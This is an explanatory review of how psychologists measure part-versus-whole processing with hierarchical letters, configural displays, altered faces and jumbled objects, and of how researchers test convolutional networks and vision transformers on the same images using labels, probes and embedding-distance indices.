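# Testing neural networks with hierarchical letters, jumbled objects, Gestalt displays and altered faces

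## What do hierarchical letters, jumbled objects and altered faces show about human vision?

To recognise a bicycle, a person has to take in both what its parts look like and how they are arranged, since the same wheels, frame, saddle and handlebars in a heap are not a bicycle. Psychologists call this arrangement the configuration, and they have long disagreed about whether people register the parts or the configuration first. *Primacy of Wholistic Processing and Global/Local Paradigm* (Kimchi, 1992) traces the disagreement to two schools. The structuralists, including Wilhelm Wundt and Edward Titchener, thought that perception assembles every object from small local sensations that experience has tied together. The Gestalt psychologists, including Max Wertheimer and Wolfgang Köhler, replied that a whole differs in kind from what its parts would lead one to predict, and that the whole determines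 how each part looks.

Experimenters make images in which the pieces and their arrangement can change independently. They build large letters out of small ones, move the parts of an object around, add the same lines to every item in a display, and turn, split or stretch faces. Researchers who study artificial neural networks (programs that learn to recognise images from large numbers of examples) have adopted these images because a network can name a photograph correctly while relying only on local pieces, such as a patch of fur. Comparing networks with people requires knowing how people respond to the images, and the human results are less uniform than short summaries tend to suggest.

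### Large letters built from small letters

In *Forest Before Trees*, Navon (1977) drew a large H or S out of many small Hs or Ss. Psychologists call such a figure a hierarchical letter, or a Navon figure. The large letter is its global level and the small letters are its local level. Because the same letters appear at both levels, neither level is more familiar or more complex, and nobody can guess the large letter from the small ones. Earlier demonstrations that people see the whole before the details lacked this control.

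In the experiment that most later work copies, 14 students saw one figure at a time for 40 milliseconds, in a randomly chosen quarter of the screen, before a grid of dots covered it. In one half of the session they pressed a key to report the large letter, and in the other half they reported the small one. The level they had to ignore could show the same letter, the other letter, or a plain rectangle. These were the average response times:

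| Level to report | Ignored level: rectangle | Ignored level: same letter | Ignored level: other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (large letter) | 462 ms | 471 ms | 477 ms |
| Local (small letters) | 573 ms | 581 ms | 664 ms |

The students reported the large letter about 110 milliseconds sooner than the small ones, even when the two matched. A conflicting large letter delayed the report of the small letters by a further 83 milliseconds, and all 14 students showed this delay. Conflicting small letters delayed the report of the large letter by only 6 milliseconds, a difference that chance could easily produce.

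Navon took this to mean that the visual system works from the global level down to the details, and two other experiments supported his view. In one, students listened for the spoken name of H or S while a hierarchical letter flashed in front of them. The large letter helped them if it matched the sound and hindered them if it did not. The small letters made no measurable difference, and only three of the students noticed them. A single letter of the same small size, shown alone, interfered with listening as much as a large one, so size was not the reason. In his last experiment, 16 students compared briefly shown patterns of nine squares in three clusters. When one pattern followed the other, the students caught 88 percent of the changes in how the clusters were arranged and 72 percent of the changes within clusters. When both patterns were on the screen together, they caught 80 and 54 percent.

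Later authors usually refer to the speed difference and the one-sided interference together as global precedence. Kimchi reserves that term for the theory that global properties come first as the percept forms. In her view, the response times establish only a global advantage, which could also arise at a later stage of processing.

The speed difference and the interference are separable. Gerlach and Poirel (2020), in *Who's got the global advantage?*, tested 337 right-handed students with the same Hs and Ss and computed both effects for each student, in standard deviations. The averages were almost equal, 0.58 for speed and 0.59 for interference, but the two effects did not correlate across students (r = 0.03), so students who were much quicker with the large letter were no more likely than others to suffer interference from it. Not every student showed the standard pattern. When only effects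 of at least 0.2 were counted, 83 percent of the students had the speed advantage, 91 percent had the interference, and 37 percent also had interference from the small letters to the large one. Soloveichick, Kimchi and Gabay, in *Functional involvement of subcortical structures in global-local processing*, found a condition in which people identified the global shape faster while the two levels interfered with each other about equally. A network that reproduces the speed difference, or some stand-in for it, has therefore reproduced only one of the two effects found in people.

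### When the effect weakens or turns round

The global level's advantage depends a good deal on the figure's size. Kimchi describes a 1979 study by Kinchla and Wolfe that used figures from 4.8 to 22.1 degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers roughly 2 degrees). People responded faster to the global level when the whole figure was smaller than about 7 degrees, and faster to the local level when it was larger. The figures in Navon's table of response times measured a little over 3 degrees, well within the range that favours the global level. But enlarging a letter also moves its strokes away from the centre of gaze, where vision is sharpest, while some of the small letters stay near it. Navon and Norman avoided this problem in 1983 by using Cs and Os, whose elements all lie on the outer edge of the figure. They found a global advantage at both 2 and 17.25 degrees, so much of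 the apparent effect of size is probably an effect of where on the retina each level falls.

The number of elements in a pattern can change whether people take in its global shape or its elements first. In *The perception of hierarchical structure*, Kimchi reports an experiment in which she tracked this order over time. Viewers saw a pattern for between about 40 and 690 milliseconds, then judged whether two new figures matched each other. People make that judgement faster when the new figures resemble what they have just seen, so the gain in speed shows what they had taken in by then. When the pattern had many small elements, viewers took in the global shape after a brief look and the elements only at longer exposures. When it had a few large elements, they took in the elements first and the global shape later. Kimchi's explanation is that many small items close together are likely to be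 the texture of one object, whereas a few large ones are likely to be separate objects or distinct parts. The kind of element also matters. Viewers saw a square at a glance when it was made of a few open L-shaped corners, but not when a few small closed squares were in the same places.

According to Kimchi, a global advantage is also less likely when the elements are widely spaced, the exposure is long, or the figure appears at a predictable place in the centre of view. This partly explains why the classic experiment worked so well, since it flashed small, dense figures for 40 milliseconds in unpredictable positions.

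In *Letters in the forest*, Lachmann, Schmitt and colleagues (2014) showed 37 students hierarchical figures under conditions close to those of reading. The figures appeared in the centre of the screen and were about 6.5 degrees high, with elements of half a degree. Half the trials used the letters C and F, and the other half used two unfamiliar shapes. The unfamiliar shapes produced both parts of global precedence, as usual. With letters, the speed advantage for the larger shape disappeared, and interference ran in both directions. Lachmann and colleagues attribute this to reading, which trains people to pick out single letters and disregard the larger shape around them. If that is right, the letter version of the test, which is the most famous, gives less stable results than the version with unfamiliar shapes.

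*Global precedence changes by environment* (Rezvani, Katanforoush and Pouretemad, 2020) pooled 51 studies to rank such influences, again in units of standard deviation. The effect was 0.79 for figure size, 0.62 for letters versus other shapes, and 0.39 for the spacing of the elements. The ranking deserves only modest trust, because the estimate for size rests on 86 participants in all and has a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.41. The task also matters. In two small experiments with circles and squares, 14 people in each, *Global and Local Visual Processing* (Rezvani, Katanforoush and colleagues, 2023) found the one-sided interference when people compared a hierarchical figure with a plain shape, but symmetrical interference when they compared two hierarchical figures.

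Evidence is mixed on whether culture affects global processing. *The influence of magnocellular and parvocellular visual information on global processing* cites several comparisons in which East Asian participants attended more to the whole than White participants did, along with several studies that disagree. In one of the comparisons, East Asian participants did better at relative judgements, which call for global processing, and White participants did better at absolute ones. On the letter task, Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026), in *Task‐specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, found similar global precedence in 102 British White and 100 Malaysian Chinese young adults. So there isn't really a single "human" value to compare a network with, and the comparison value has to come from people who saw the same figures under comparable conditions.

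### When extra lines make a task easier

Kimchi has argued for decades that hierarchical letters have a more basic problem. The parts of a large H made of small Ss are two uprights and a crossbar, not the Ss, because small Ts or dots in the same positions would make the same H. The figure therefore contrasts a larger unit with a smaller one, whereas the Gestalt psychologists cared about the contrast between parts and the relations among them.

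A display from James Pomerantz and colleagues, published in the same year as the hierarchical letters, comes closer. Three of four positions on a screen hold a short line that slopes one way, and the fourth holds a line that slopes the other way. People need some time to find the odd one. The experimenters then add the same corner, a horizontal and a vertical line that meet at a right angle, to all four positions. The corner forms a triangle with a line of one slope and an arrow with a line of the other. People find a triangle among arrows much faster than they found the odd line without the corners, which is called the configural superiority effect.

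The added corner is identical in every position, so it contains no information about which position is odd. People still find the odd one faster when the corner is added. If they compared the items line by line, the extra lines could only slow them down, so they must be responding to a property that the lines have only in combination, such as closure (whether the lines enclose an area).

Kimchi describes a second demonstration, which begins with four single lines: one vertical, one horizontal and two oblique. The two oblique lines are the hardest pair to tell apart. She then combined such lines into a square, a diamond, a plus sign and an X. The square and diamond were among the hardest pairs to tell apart, even though one has vertical and horizontal sides and the other has oblique ones. So were the plus and X. The square and plus, which share their line orientations, were as easy to tell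 apart as the square and X. Performance could be predicted from whether the figures shared an arrangement (closed or open), but not from how easily their lines could be told apart.

She also tested the two ideas in one experiment, using hierarchical figures that differed in closure or in line orientation, at either the global or the local level. People sorted the figures faster by their global level than by their local level only when the small elements differed in orientation, not when they differed in closure. Small elements can thus have configural properties, and large size alone does not give the same advantage as a configural property. Tests with hierarchical letters and tests with triangles and arrows therefore measure different things in people, and presumably in networks.

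### Faces

Psychologists have claimed that perception depends on the whole more strongly for faces than for any other objects. All faces share one basic layout, eyes above nose above mouth, which researchers call the first-order relations. Individual faces differ in their features and in the distances between those features, which are called the second-order relations. The basic layout alone is enough for people to see a face, as they do in Arcimboldo's paintings of fruit arranged in that layout. Telling one person from another is harder, and experimenters have altered faces in five main ways to find out what this ability depends on.

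The simplest alteration is to turn the face upside down. Leong and colleagues showed 202 participants a face from the front for 400 milliseconds, followed by three faces turned partly to the side, and asked which was the same person. Participants chose correctly on 78.6 percent of upright trials and 53.6 percent of inverted ones, where guessing would give 33 percent. Inverting a photograph preserves every feature and every distance, so the drop in accuracy must come from how people process inverted faces. Researchers disagree about whether inversion abolishes the perception of the face as a whole, weakens it, or makes everything about the face harder to perceive. Inversion also impairs the recognition of other objects, though less.

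Composite faces join the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's. Viewers see two composites in turn, ignore the bottom halves and decide whether the top halves are the same. When the halves line up, they seem to fuse into a new person, and viewers tend to call two identical top halves different. Sliding the bottom half to one side removes the illusion; Leong and colleagues slid it by a quarter of its width. The composite effect is the difference between the aligned and misaligned conditions. Unlike inversion, it directly shows the whole interfering with the perception of a part. However, experimenters have also found the effect with other objects on which the viewers were experts, and some researchers now attribute it to a general difficulty with selective attention.

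In the part-whole test, by contrast, seeing the whole helps. A participant studies a face and then has to pick out one part, such as the nose. In the whole condition, the choice is between two complete faces that differ only in the nose. In the part condition, it is between two noses by themselves. Leong and colleagues measured 77.7 percent correct with whole faces and 67.6 percent with isolated parts, against 50 percent for guessing. Tanaka and Farah, who introduced the test, found no such benefit for the parts of houses. In a later study, people who had learned the parts in isolation did worse when those parts appeared inside a face, so some of the benefit may come from testing people on the same kind of image that they studied.

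Thatcher faces are named after a photograph of Margaret Thatcher in which the psychologist Peter Thompson, in 1980, turned only the eyes and mouth upside down. The altered face looks grotesque when upright but almost normal when the whole picture is upside down, although the eyes and mouth still point the opposite way to the rest of the face. Viewers miss this mismatch because inversion disrupts their perception of how the features relate to the face.

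The last comparison is between changing the spacing of features and replacing the features themselves. Experimenters change spacing by moving the eyes apart or raising the mouth, without altering any feature. They change features by substituting another person's eyes in the same position. Studies commonly find that inversion harms the detection of new spacing more than the detection of new features, but this depends on the size of each change, and a shift of a few pixels is not comparable to an entirely different pair of eyes. For upright faces, Kimchi cites some studies in which spacing dominated and others in which features mattered a great deal. When she and Amishav made the two kinds of change equally easy to see, neither dominated, and people processed spacing and features together as inseparable aspects of the face.

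Papers describe all of these results as "holistic" or "configural" processing, but neither word has a single meaning. Kimchi found two senses of "holistic" (which she then spelled "wholistic") in the older literature. In one, people process properties that depend on relations among the parts, such as symmetry, before the parts themselves. In the other, people process the object as a single unit with no separate properties. In work on faces, "configural" may refer to the basic layout of the features, the distances between them, or both. The working definition is often just a score on one of the tests.

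The scores do not measure a single ability either. In the data of Leong and colleagues, people with better memory for faces had larger inversion and part-whole effects (correlations of 0.39 and 0.31), but their composite effects were no larger. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, put inversion, part-whole and face memory on one component and the composite effect on another. The tests are only modestly reliable, which lowers the correlations between them, so the composite effect may be less separate from the other measures than it appears. Even so, these results are a reason to distrust any claim that a system "processes faces holistically" if it is based on only one test.

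### Objects with their parts moved

Jumbled objects test configuration more directly. The experimenter cuts up a picture of an object, such as a kettle, and puts the pieces back in the wrong places. Cave and Kosslyn did this with drawings in 1993, and people named the scrambled objects more slowly and with more errors than objects with their parts in place. The location of the cuts had much less effect.

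Jumbling an object's parts makes it harder to name, but people can usually still name it. A trunk identifies an elephant wherever it is attached, and a viewer with enough time can work out the answer from a few telling parts. Correctly naming a jumbled picture is therefore weak evidence about what someone has seen. A person who answers "elephant" usually also sees at once that something is badly wrong with it, and would not confuse the picture with one of an intact elephant. Naming an object and noticing how its parts are arranged are different abilities, and a network could have the first without the second.

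### How image networks are built

The networks in these comparisons receive an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and process it in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. A layer is made up of units, and each unit produces one number, called its activation. Adjustable values called weights determine how a unit combines its inputs. During training, a program repeatedly changes the weights to bring the last layer's output, such as a score for each of a thousand object categories, closer to the desired answer.

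A convolutional network computes its layers with small filters, which are grids of weights, often three by three. The network slides each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge of a certain slope. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, so they can respond to corners, textures and eventually larger pieces of objects.

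A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it. With three-by-three filters, a first-layer unit's receptive field is three pixels wide. A second-layer unit draws on three neighbouring first-layer units, so its field is five pixels wide, and each further layer adds two more. Networks make receptive fields grow faster by shrinking the grid between layers, until units near the end can cover the entire image. A large receptive field lets a unit respond to the arrangement of distant parts but does not guarantee that it will. Many convolutional networks also average each filter's responses over all positions just before assigning a label. The average reflects how strongly a piece was present but not where it was, unless earlier layers have already encoded position in their responses.

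Vision transformers can combine information from the whole image in their first layer, without this gradual widening. They cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. A typical model divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the lists of all patches, so even patches at opposite corners can affect each other. The network computes the weights from the lists themselves. Attention alone takes no account of the order of the patches, so designers add numbers that encode each patch's position. Without these numbers, shuffling the patches would leave the network's answer unchanged.

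In either kind of network, a layer's activations for an image form a long list of numbers, called the image's embedding in that layer. These numbers work like coordinates, so the distance between two images shows how differently the layer represents them. Because an ordinary image network takes the same time to process every picture, researchers often use these distances in place of the response times that psychologists collect from people.

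## How is a human perceptual effect measured in a neural network?

Navon measured global precedence by response time, in milliseconds. An ordinary image network is feedforward, meaning that activity passes through its layers once, from first to last, whatever the image, so it has no response times to compare. Researchers therefore have to measure something else in place of response time. The readout is the way they take an answer from the network: its class label, a written reply, a classifier trained on its activations, its performance after retraining, or the distances between its embeddings. The choice of readout matters because the same network can appear insensitive to shape under one readout and sensitive to it under another.

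### Labels and written answers

A network that names objects will put a label on any image, including one whose cues contradict each other. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made such images with style transfer, a technique that repaints the content of one picture in the surface texture of another. The result might be a knife with the skin of an elephant. If the network's label is "knife", it has followed the shape, and if the label is "elephant", it has followed the texture. The usual score is the shape bias:

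shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A shape bias above 50 percent means that the network chooses the shape label more often than the texture label. The calculation excludes images that receive any other label, and there can be many of them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on 1,200 of these images. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled 11.7 percent of the images by shape and 48.4 percent by texture, which gives a shape bias of 19.5 percent. Its label matched neither cue on the other 40 percent or so.

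Shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without any improvement in the use of shape. Hermann and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained to name objects with one trained to work out how far a picture had been rotated, after giving both new output layers that named objects. Shape bias was 21.9 percent for the first network and 32.3 percent for the second. The two networks labelled almost the same share of images by shape (13.5 and 14.2 percent), but the second labelled far fewer by texture (29.8 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the first). A shape bias score is therefore hard to interpret unless both shares are reported with it.

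Shape also differs from configuration. A network could label the elephant-skinned knife correctly from the point of the blade, without registering how blade and handle fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) introduced a separate measure of configuration, the Configural Shape Score. Across 86 networks, shape bias did not fully account for the scores.

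Class labels also have a more practical limit. ImageNet's thousand categories do not include a large H or a small S, so a network trained on them cannot name either level of a hierarchical letter. A researcher can instead ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, which large letter an image shows. But Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) point out in *MindSet* that such questions are informative only if the written answers reliably reflect how the model processes the image. Earlier parts of a conversation can also affect the answer, so it is safer to start a new conversation for every image. When Biscione and colleagues tried GPT-4 soon after its release, they showed it the silhouette of a banana and then an aeroplane drawn in texture, and it sometimes called the aeroplane a banana.

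### Which cue wins, and which cues a network can use

When an image contains conflicting cues, the label a network gives it shows which cue the network prefers. A person who sorts red squares with red circles prefers colour but can still see shape. Whether a network can use a cue at all is a question of competence and needs a different test. Noam Chomsky separated competence from performance in linguistics. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* gives a common definition of competence as the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity, and of performance as observable behaviour. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, used the distinction to ask when a machine's odd behaviour reflects a deep difference from people and when it is only superficial.

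One way to test competence is to train a small classifier on the activations of a network whose weights stay frozen. Hermann and colleagues did this with the same conflicting images. For a given layer, they trained one linear classifier to report the shape and another to report the texture. Each classifier only added up weighted activations to score 16 possible answers, so guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time. Using the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the classifiers got the shape right 77.9 percent of the time and the texture 65.6 percent. AlexNet's own labels matched the shape on only 19.3 percent of the images and the texture on 32.1 percent. For ResNet-50, the added classifier got the shape right 66.2 percent of the time, and the network's own labels matched it 16.3 percent of the time. Both networks contained a good deal of information about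 shape that their labels did not reflect.

However, the added classifier learns from labelled examples and may pick up information that the network itself never uses. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains the information in a simple form. Failure is harder to interpret because the information might be absent, or the classifier might be too simple or have had too little training.

Retraining the whole network tests whether a network of that design can learn to use a cue. Hermann and colleagues made 3,250 images of hierarchical letters, using every combination of two different letters of the alphabet in five positions, with tilts of up to 45 degrees. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks to report either the large letter or the small ones. Both designs learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet also learned it from fewer examples and in less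 training time. The convolutional design therefore does not prevent a network from using the global level. These results don't show which level matters in a network trained on photographs, however, because the training here taught the ability that the experiment measured.

Written answers can measure either a model's preference or its competence, depending on the question. "What do you see?" lets the model report either level, while "What is the large letter?" tests whether it can report the global level when told to. If a model shown a large H made of small S's answers "S" to the first question and "H" to the second, it has a local preference and global competence.

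Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, avoided training networks on the effects they were looking for. They argue that finding an effect in a network trained to show it proves nothing, although it would be interesting if a network could not learn the effect at all. They wanted a measure that they could apply to both people and ready-made networks, and that would work with images that have no ImageNet label.

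### From search times to distances

Their solution was to restate each perceptual effect as a comparison between distances. For people, the distances come from visual search, the same find-the-odd-one-out task that revealed the configural superiority effect. The more the odd image differs from the others, the less time the search takes. The reciprocal of the search time therefore increases with the perceived difference, and Jacob and colleagues use it as the distance between images A and B:

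d(A, B) = 1 / t(A, B)

If someone needs half a second to find A among copies of B, the distance between A and B is 2 per second. If they need two seconds to find A among copies of C, the distance between A and C is 0.5 per second.

*Using compositionality to understand parts in whole objects* gives two reasons for choosing the reciprocal over the many other formulas that turn short search times into large distances. First, reciprocal search times satisfy the mathematical conditions for a distance, one of which is that the direct route from A to C is never longer than a detour through B. Second, they have a natural interpretation under a common theory of search, in which evidence about the odd item builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. If the threshold is k and evidence builds up at a steady rate r, the search time is t = k/r, so 1/t = r/k. The reciprocal is therefore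 proportional to the rate at which evidence arrives, which should be higher for images that differ more.

Search has advantages over asking people to rate how different two images look. Each search has a right answer, whereas raters have to invent their own scale, and their ratings may reflect an object's meaning or name as well as its appearance. Search times are quite consistent from person to person. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched for the odd item in arrays built from 32 natural objects, which form 496 pairs. They chose the correct side 98.8 percent of the time, and the average search times of the even-numbered and odd-numbered participants correlated at 0.91.

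*Predicting how surface texture and shape combine in the human visual system* describes weaknesses in this method. The reciprocal of the search time for the same two images changes with the number of items in the array. The search time also includes the time taken to choose and make a response, which is unrelated to how different the images look. For example, if two searches take 0.2 and 0.8 seconds and each response adds 0.4 seconds, the distances should differ by a factor of four, but the recorded times of 0.6 and 1.2 seconds make them differ by only a factor of two. The added time preserves the order of the distances but changes their proportions. For some effects, Jacob and colleagues used the extra search time per added item, which removes any fixed delay. For hierarchical figures they used plain search times, so the human value is probably a little too close to zero.

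Network distances are easier to obtain. Jacob and colleagues gave each image to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and recorded the activations in 37 successive layers. To find the distance between two images in a layer, they subtracted the activations unit by unit, squared the differences, added them up and took the square root. This is the Euclidean distance, which extends straight-line distance to thousands of dimensions.

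A human distance in units of one over seconds cannot be set directly against a network distance in units of activation. Jacob and colleagues therefore combined the two distances that define each effect into an index:

index = (d₁ − d₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

Since distances are never negative, the index lies between −1 and 1. It is zero when the two distances are equal, one third when d₁ is twice d₂, and 1 when d₂ is zero. Multiplying both distances by the same number leaves the index unchanged, so the units no longer matter.

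For hierarchical figures, they combined seven shapes at the global level with the same seven at the local level, which makes 49 figures. Among these, 147 pairs differ only in the large shape and another 147 only in the small ones. With d_global as the average distance for the first group and d_local as the average for the second,

global advantage index = (d_global − d_local) / (d_global + d_local)

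A positive index means that changing the large shape makes more difference than changing the small shapes, as in human search. The index corresponds to the speed advantage of the global level in Navon's experiment, but it doesn't measure the interference between levels.

For Thatcher faces, d_upright is the distance between the normal and the altered face when both are upright, and d_inverted is the distance when both are upside down:

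Thatcher index = (d_upright − d_inverted) / (d_upright + d_inverted)

People notice the alteration more easily in upright faces, so their index is positive. Jacob and colleagues made 20 pairs of faces for the networks but had no human search times for those pairs. They took the human value from an earlier study in which people had rated the similarity of other faces from 1 to 7, and subtracted each rating from 7. Because the faces and the kind of measurement differed between people and networks, a match in the sign of the two indices is more meaningful than a match in their size.

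An index also depends on which layer is measured. Jacob and colleagues counted an effect as present only if it appeared in the last fully connected layer, whose activations determine the label. This rule excluded some effects that appeared in earlier layers and then vanished. Even in the last layer, a large distance between two images shows that the network represents them differently, but they may still receive the same label.

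### A global advantage without any learning

An index can be positive without any learning, because of the images or the network's design. Computing the index from raw pixels tests whether the images alone make it positive. Turning two faces upside down moves their pixels but leaves the differences between them the same, so a Thatcher index computed from pixels is always zero.

The same check is possible for hierarchical letters. The following example is invented for illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Draw an H and an S on a grid of five by five cells:

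```
H        S
#...#    #####
#...#    #....
#####    #####
#...#    ....#
#...#    #####
```

On a five-by-five grid, the H fills 13 cells, the S fills 17, and they differ in 8. In a hierarchical letter, each filled cell of the large letter is replaced by a small letter drawn on its own five-by-five grid of pixels. If a large H is made of small Hs, changing the large letter to an S adds or removes 8 small Hs of 13 pixels each, so 8 × 13 = 104 pixels change. Changing the small letters to Ss instead changes 8 pixels in each of the 13 small letters, which is also 104 pixels. The two distances are equal, so the global advantage index is zero.

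We can now add a processing step that involves no learning by replacing each small letter with the total amount of ink in it. Convolutional networks do something similar when they pool, which means merging neighbouring values to shrink the grid. The picture becomes a five-by-five grid of numbers, with 13 for a small H, 17 for a small S and 0 for an empty cell. Changing the large letter alters 8 of these numbers by 13 each, a Euclidean distance of √(8 × 13²), or about 36.8. Changing the small letters alters 13 numbers by 4 each, a distance of √(13 × 4²), or about 14.4. The index is now (36.8 − 14.4) / (36.8 + 14.4), or about +0.44.

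Adding up the ink preserves the positions of the small letters but loses almost everything about their shape. If the two small letters had contained the same amount of ink, swapping one for the other would not have changed the sums, and the index would have been +1. The index also depends on how distance is measured. Some researchers use cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of activations and ignores their overall strength. By that measure, a large H made of 13s is identical to a large H made of 17s, so even this example would give +1.

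Pooling alone can therefore produce a strong global advantage. A positive index in a trained network is evidence that it learned to respond to wholes only if an untrained network with the same layers and random weights scores lower. Jacob and colleagues ran this control and found a global advantage in the untrained VGG-16 but not in the trained one, which changed the interpretation of their result.

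Untrained networks can also pass a test for trivial reasons. In one experiment, an untrained network seemed to match perfectly a rule about how neurons in the monkey visual system respond to several objects at once. It did so only because it barely distinguished one image from another. Any two natural images produced nearly the same activations in the layer tested, with an average correlation of 0.98.

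### The MindSet: Vision toolbox

For a long time, anyone who wanted to run such tests had to redraw the figures from old psychology papers. MindSet: Vision, by Biscione and colleagues, makes the tests easier to run by providing free images and testing code for 30 psychological findings. Users can change the size, colours and number of the images, or generate new ones. The collection does not include Navon's letters, but its "texturised" objects, whose outlines are filled with a repeated character, resemble them.

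Biscione and colleagues built the toolbox because they distrust the usual way of comparing networks with people. The best-known benchmark, Brain-Score, ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour, mostly for images not altered to test a hypothesis. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape, texture and background go together, so a network that relies on texture can predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape. Two members of the team, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers, had found that scene backgrounds largely accounted for Brain-Score's predictions for two visual areas of the brain. Only images that separate these cues can rule out such accidental agreement.

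They recommend a readout for each set of images. Class labels suit altered pictures of ImageNet objects that people recognise without difficulty. Distances suit comparisons between complete images, including unfamiliar ones. A trained classifier or estimator, which they call a decoder, suits questions about one element of an image, such as the size of a circle. These are some of the sets that concern parts and wholes:

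| Images | Recommended readout | Human-like result |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of single dots, then the same pairs with an identical dot added to both | Embedding distances | The added dot makes the pair easier to tell apart |
| Line figures with one part moved, so that the relation between parts either changes or stays the same | Embedding distances | A changed relation makes the figure less similar to the original |
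| Normal and Thatcher faces, upright and inverted | Embedding distances | The two faces are more similar when inverted |
| Silhouettes with the top half mirrored, which keeps most local features | Class labels | Accuracy falls |
| Drawings made of dots, line segments or texture | Class labels | Accuracy stays high |
| A circle surrounded by larger or smaller circles | Decoder trained on scrambled versions | The central circle seems larger among small ones |

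The toolbox includes no data from human participants. Biscione and colleagues argue that the direction of each effect is well established, and that a fixed set of human scores would tempt researchers to tune networks to it. This is reasonable for robust effects, but human studies of hierarchical letters show that even the direction of an effect can depend on the size and spacing of the figures. Anyone who changes the default images should therefore check that people still respond to them as expected.

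They tried 15 networks on 9 of the experiments, mainly as a demonstration, and warned that the results can easily mislead. The statistics treat images as participants. Because there can be thousands of images and a network's responses vary little, a tiny difference can be highly significant. Choosing the layer with the largest effect can also mislead, because at least one of dozens of layers is likely to show some effect. For example, the distances in most of the networks suggested that they represented a partly hidden shape as complete, as people do, but across all the layers the effect was very small and inconsistent. Most of the decoders could not transfer what they had learned from scrambled images to the illusions, and some estimated a shape at ten times its true size, an error that reflects the decoder more than the network's susceptibility to illusions.

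### Are the images too unfamiliar to be a fair test?

A network trained on ImageNet has processed many photographs of dogs and teapots in natural surroundings, but few if any images of large squares made of small circles on a plain background. Training did not adjust its weights for such images, so its activations in response to them may be more or less accidental. A local advantage on hierarchical figures would then be weak evidence of how the network processes photographs.

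Jacob and colleagues reply that the figures are just as artificial for people, who still respond to them sensibly, often without having seen anything like them before. Biscione and colleagues similarly point out that a child with no previous experience of line drawings can recognise the objects in them, whereas networks need training on drawings to reach human accuracy.

This is a good answer if the claim is that a network models human vision, because people can handle new kinds of images and a model of their vision should too. It is a much weaker defence of any particular explanation for a network's failure. A poor score might mean that the network relies on local pieces, or that its processing has broken down altogether on a strange image, and the comparison with humans does not help to show which.

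The phrase "without ever having seen anything like them" also gives people somewhat too much credit. In an article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Judy Borowski and Christina Funke stress that people bring a lifetime of visual learning to such tests. Most adults have spent years looking at letters, diagrams and patterned surfaces, and Lachmann and colleagues found that letters and unfamiliar shapes produce different effects even in the same readers. Borowski and Funke also describe tests in which images are cropped progressively until they are unrecognisable. Earlier comparisons using such tests had reported a pattern of differences between people and machines, but matching the test conditions led to quite different conclusions. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean the habit of judging other systems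 against an exaggerated view of human ability. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) likewise warns that a human point of view can distort the interpretation of a network's results.

The objection that the images are unfamiliar is stronger for some results than for others. Unfamiliarity is an obvious explanation when a network fails to name a drawing made of dots, but a poor one when a network still names silhouettes correctly after their top halves have been mirrored, because unfamiliar images should lower accuracy. Hierarchical figures scored by distances lack this check because the test has no correct answer. Researchers can add one by training classifiers on the frozen activations to identify the large and small shapes. If both classifiers succeed on new figures, the network at least represents both levels,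 and the index compares two things that the network can distinguish.

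## Do image classifiers respond more to the large letter or to the small ones?

Convolutional networks trained on photographs usually respond more to the small elements of a hierarchical figure than to its large shape, which is the opposite of what people do. But at least one convolutional network responds more to the large shape before any training, and others have learned to name large letters accurately when trained to do so. Among networks trained on photographs, only plain vision transformers have come close to how people respond.

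### How training changes VGG-16

Jacob and colleagues computed the global advantage index for each layer of VGG-16. The trained network had a slight global advantage in its first layers, but in later layers the index dropped quickly and turned negative, meaning that changing the small shapes altered the activations more than changing the large one did. VGG-16 with random weights had a clear global advantage.

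Pooling probably explains the untrained network's result. VGG-16 has five pooling layers, each keeping only the largest value in every two-by-two block of its grid. As in the example with totals of ink, this preserves the positions of the small shapes better than their form. The trained network has the same pooling layers, but its filters have presumably become so selective for edges, corners and curves that the differences between small shapes survive the pooling and outweigh the differences in their arrangement.

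Jacob and colleagues were surprised by the local advantage, because units in the later layers receive input from the whole image. They found no global advantage in the final layers of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 either, although these convolutional networks differ greatly in depth. A second VGG-16, trained with a different random seed, gave similar results, as did other measures of distance. The result is therefore fairly general for trained convolutional networks, but it is less secure for untrained ones because VGG-16 is the only untrained network in their comparison.

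They conclude that training on objects "abolishes the global advantage" of the network's design. This may be too strong, because the index compares two distances and cannot show which changed. In an invented example, a new large shape moves the activations by 30 before training and new small shapes move them by 10, so the index is +0.5. If the distances after training are 60 and 120, the index is −0.33, even though the response to the large shape has doubled. Training may have added a strong response to details without removing the response to the whole.

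Hermann and colleagues provide some evidence on what the later layers retain, although they used images of objects with conflicting textures rather than hierarchical letters. They trained classifiers to identify shape from each network's frozen activations. These classifiers did well with AlexNet's convolutional layers, but less well with the fully connected layers that follow. In ResNet-50, accuracy for shape fell after the final averaging step. So both networks lost some information about shape shortly before assigning a label.

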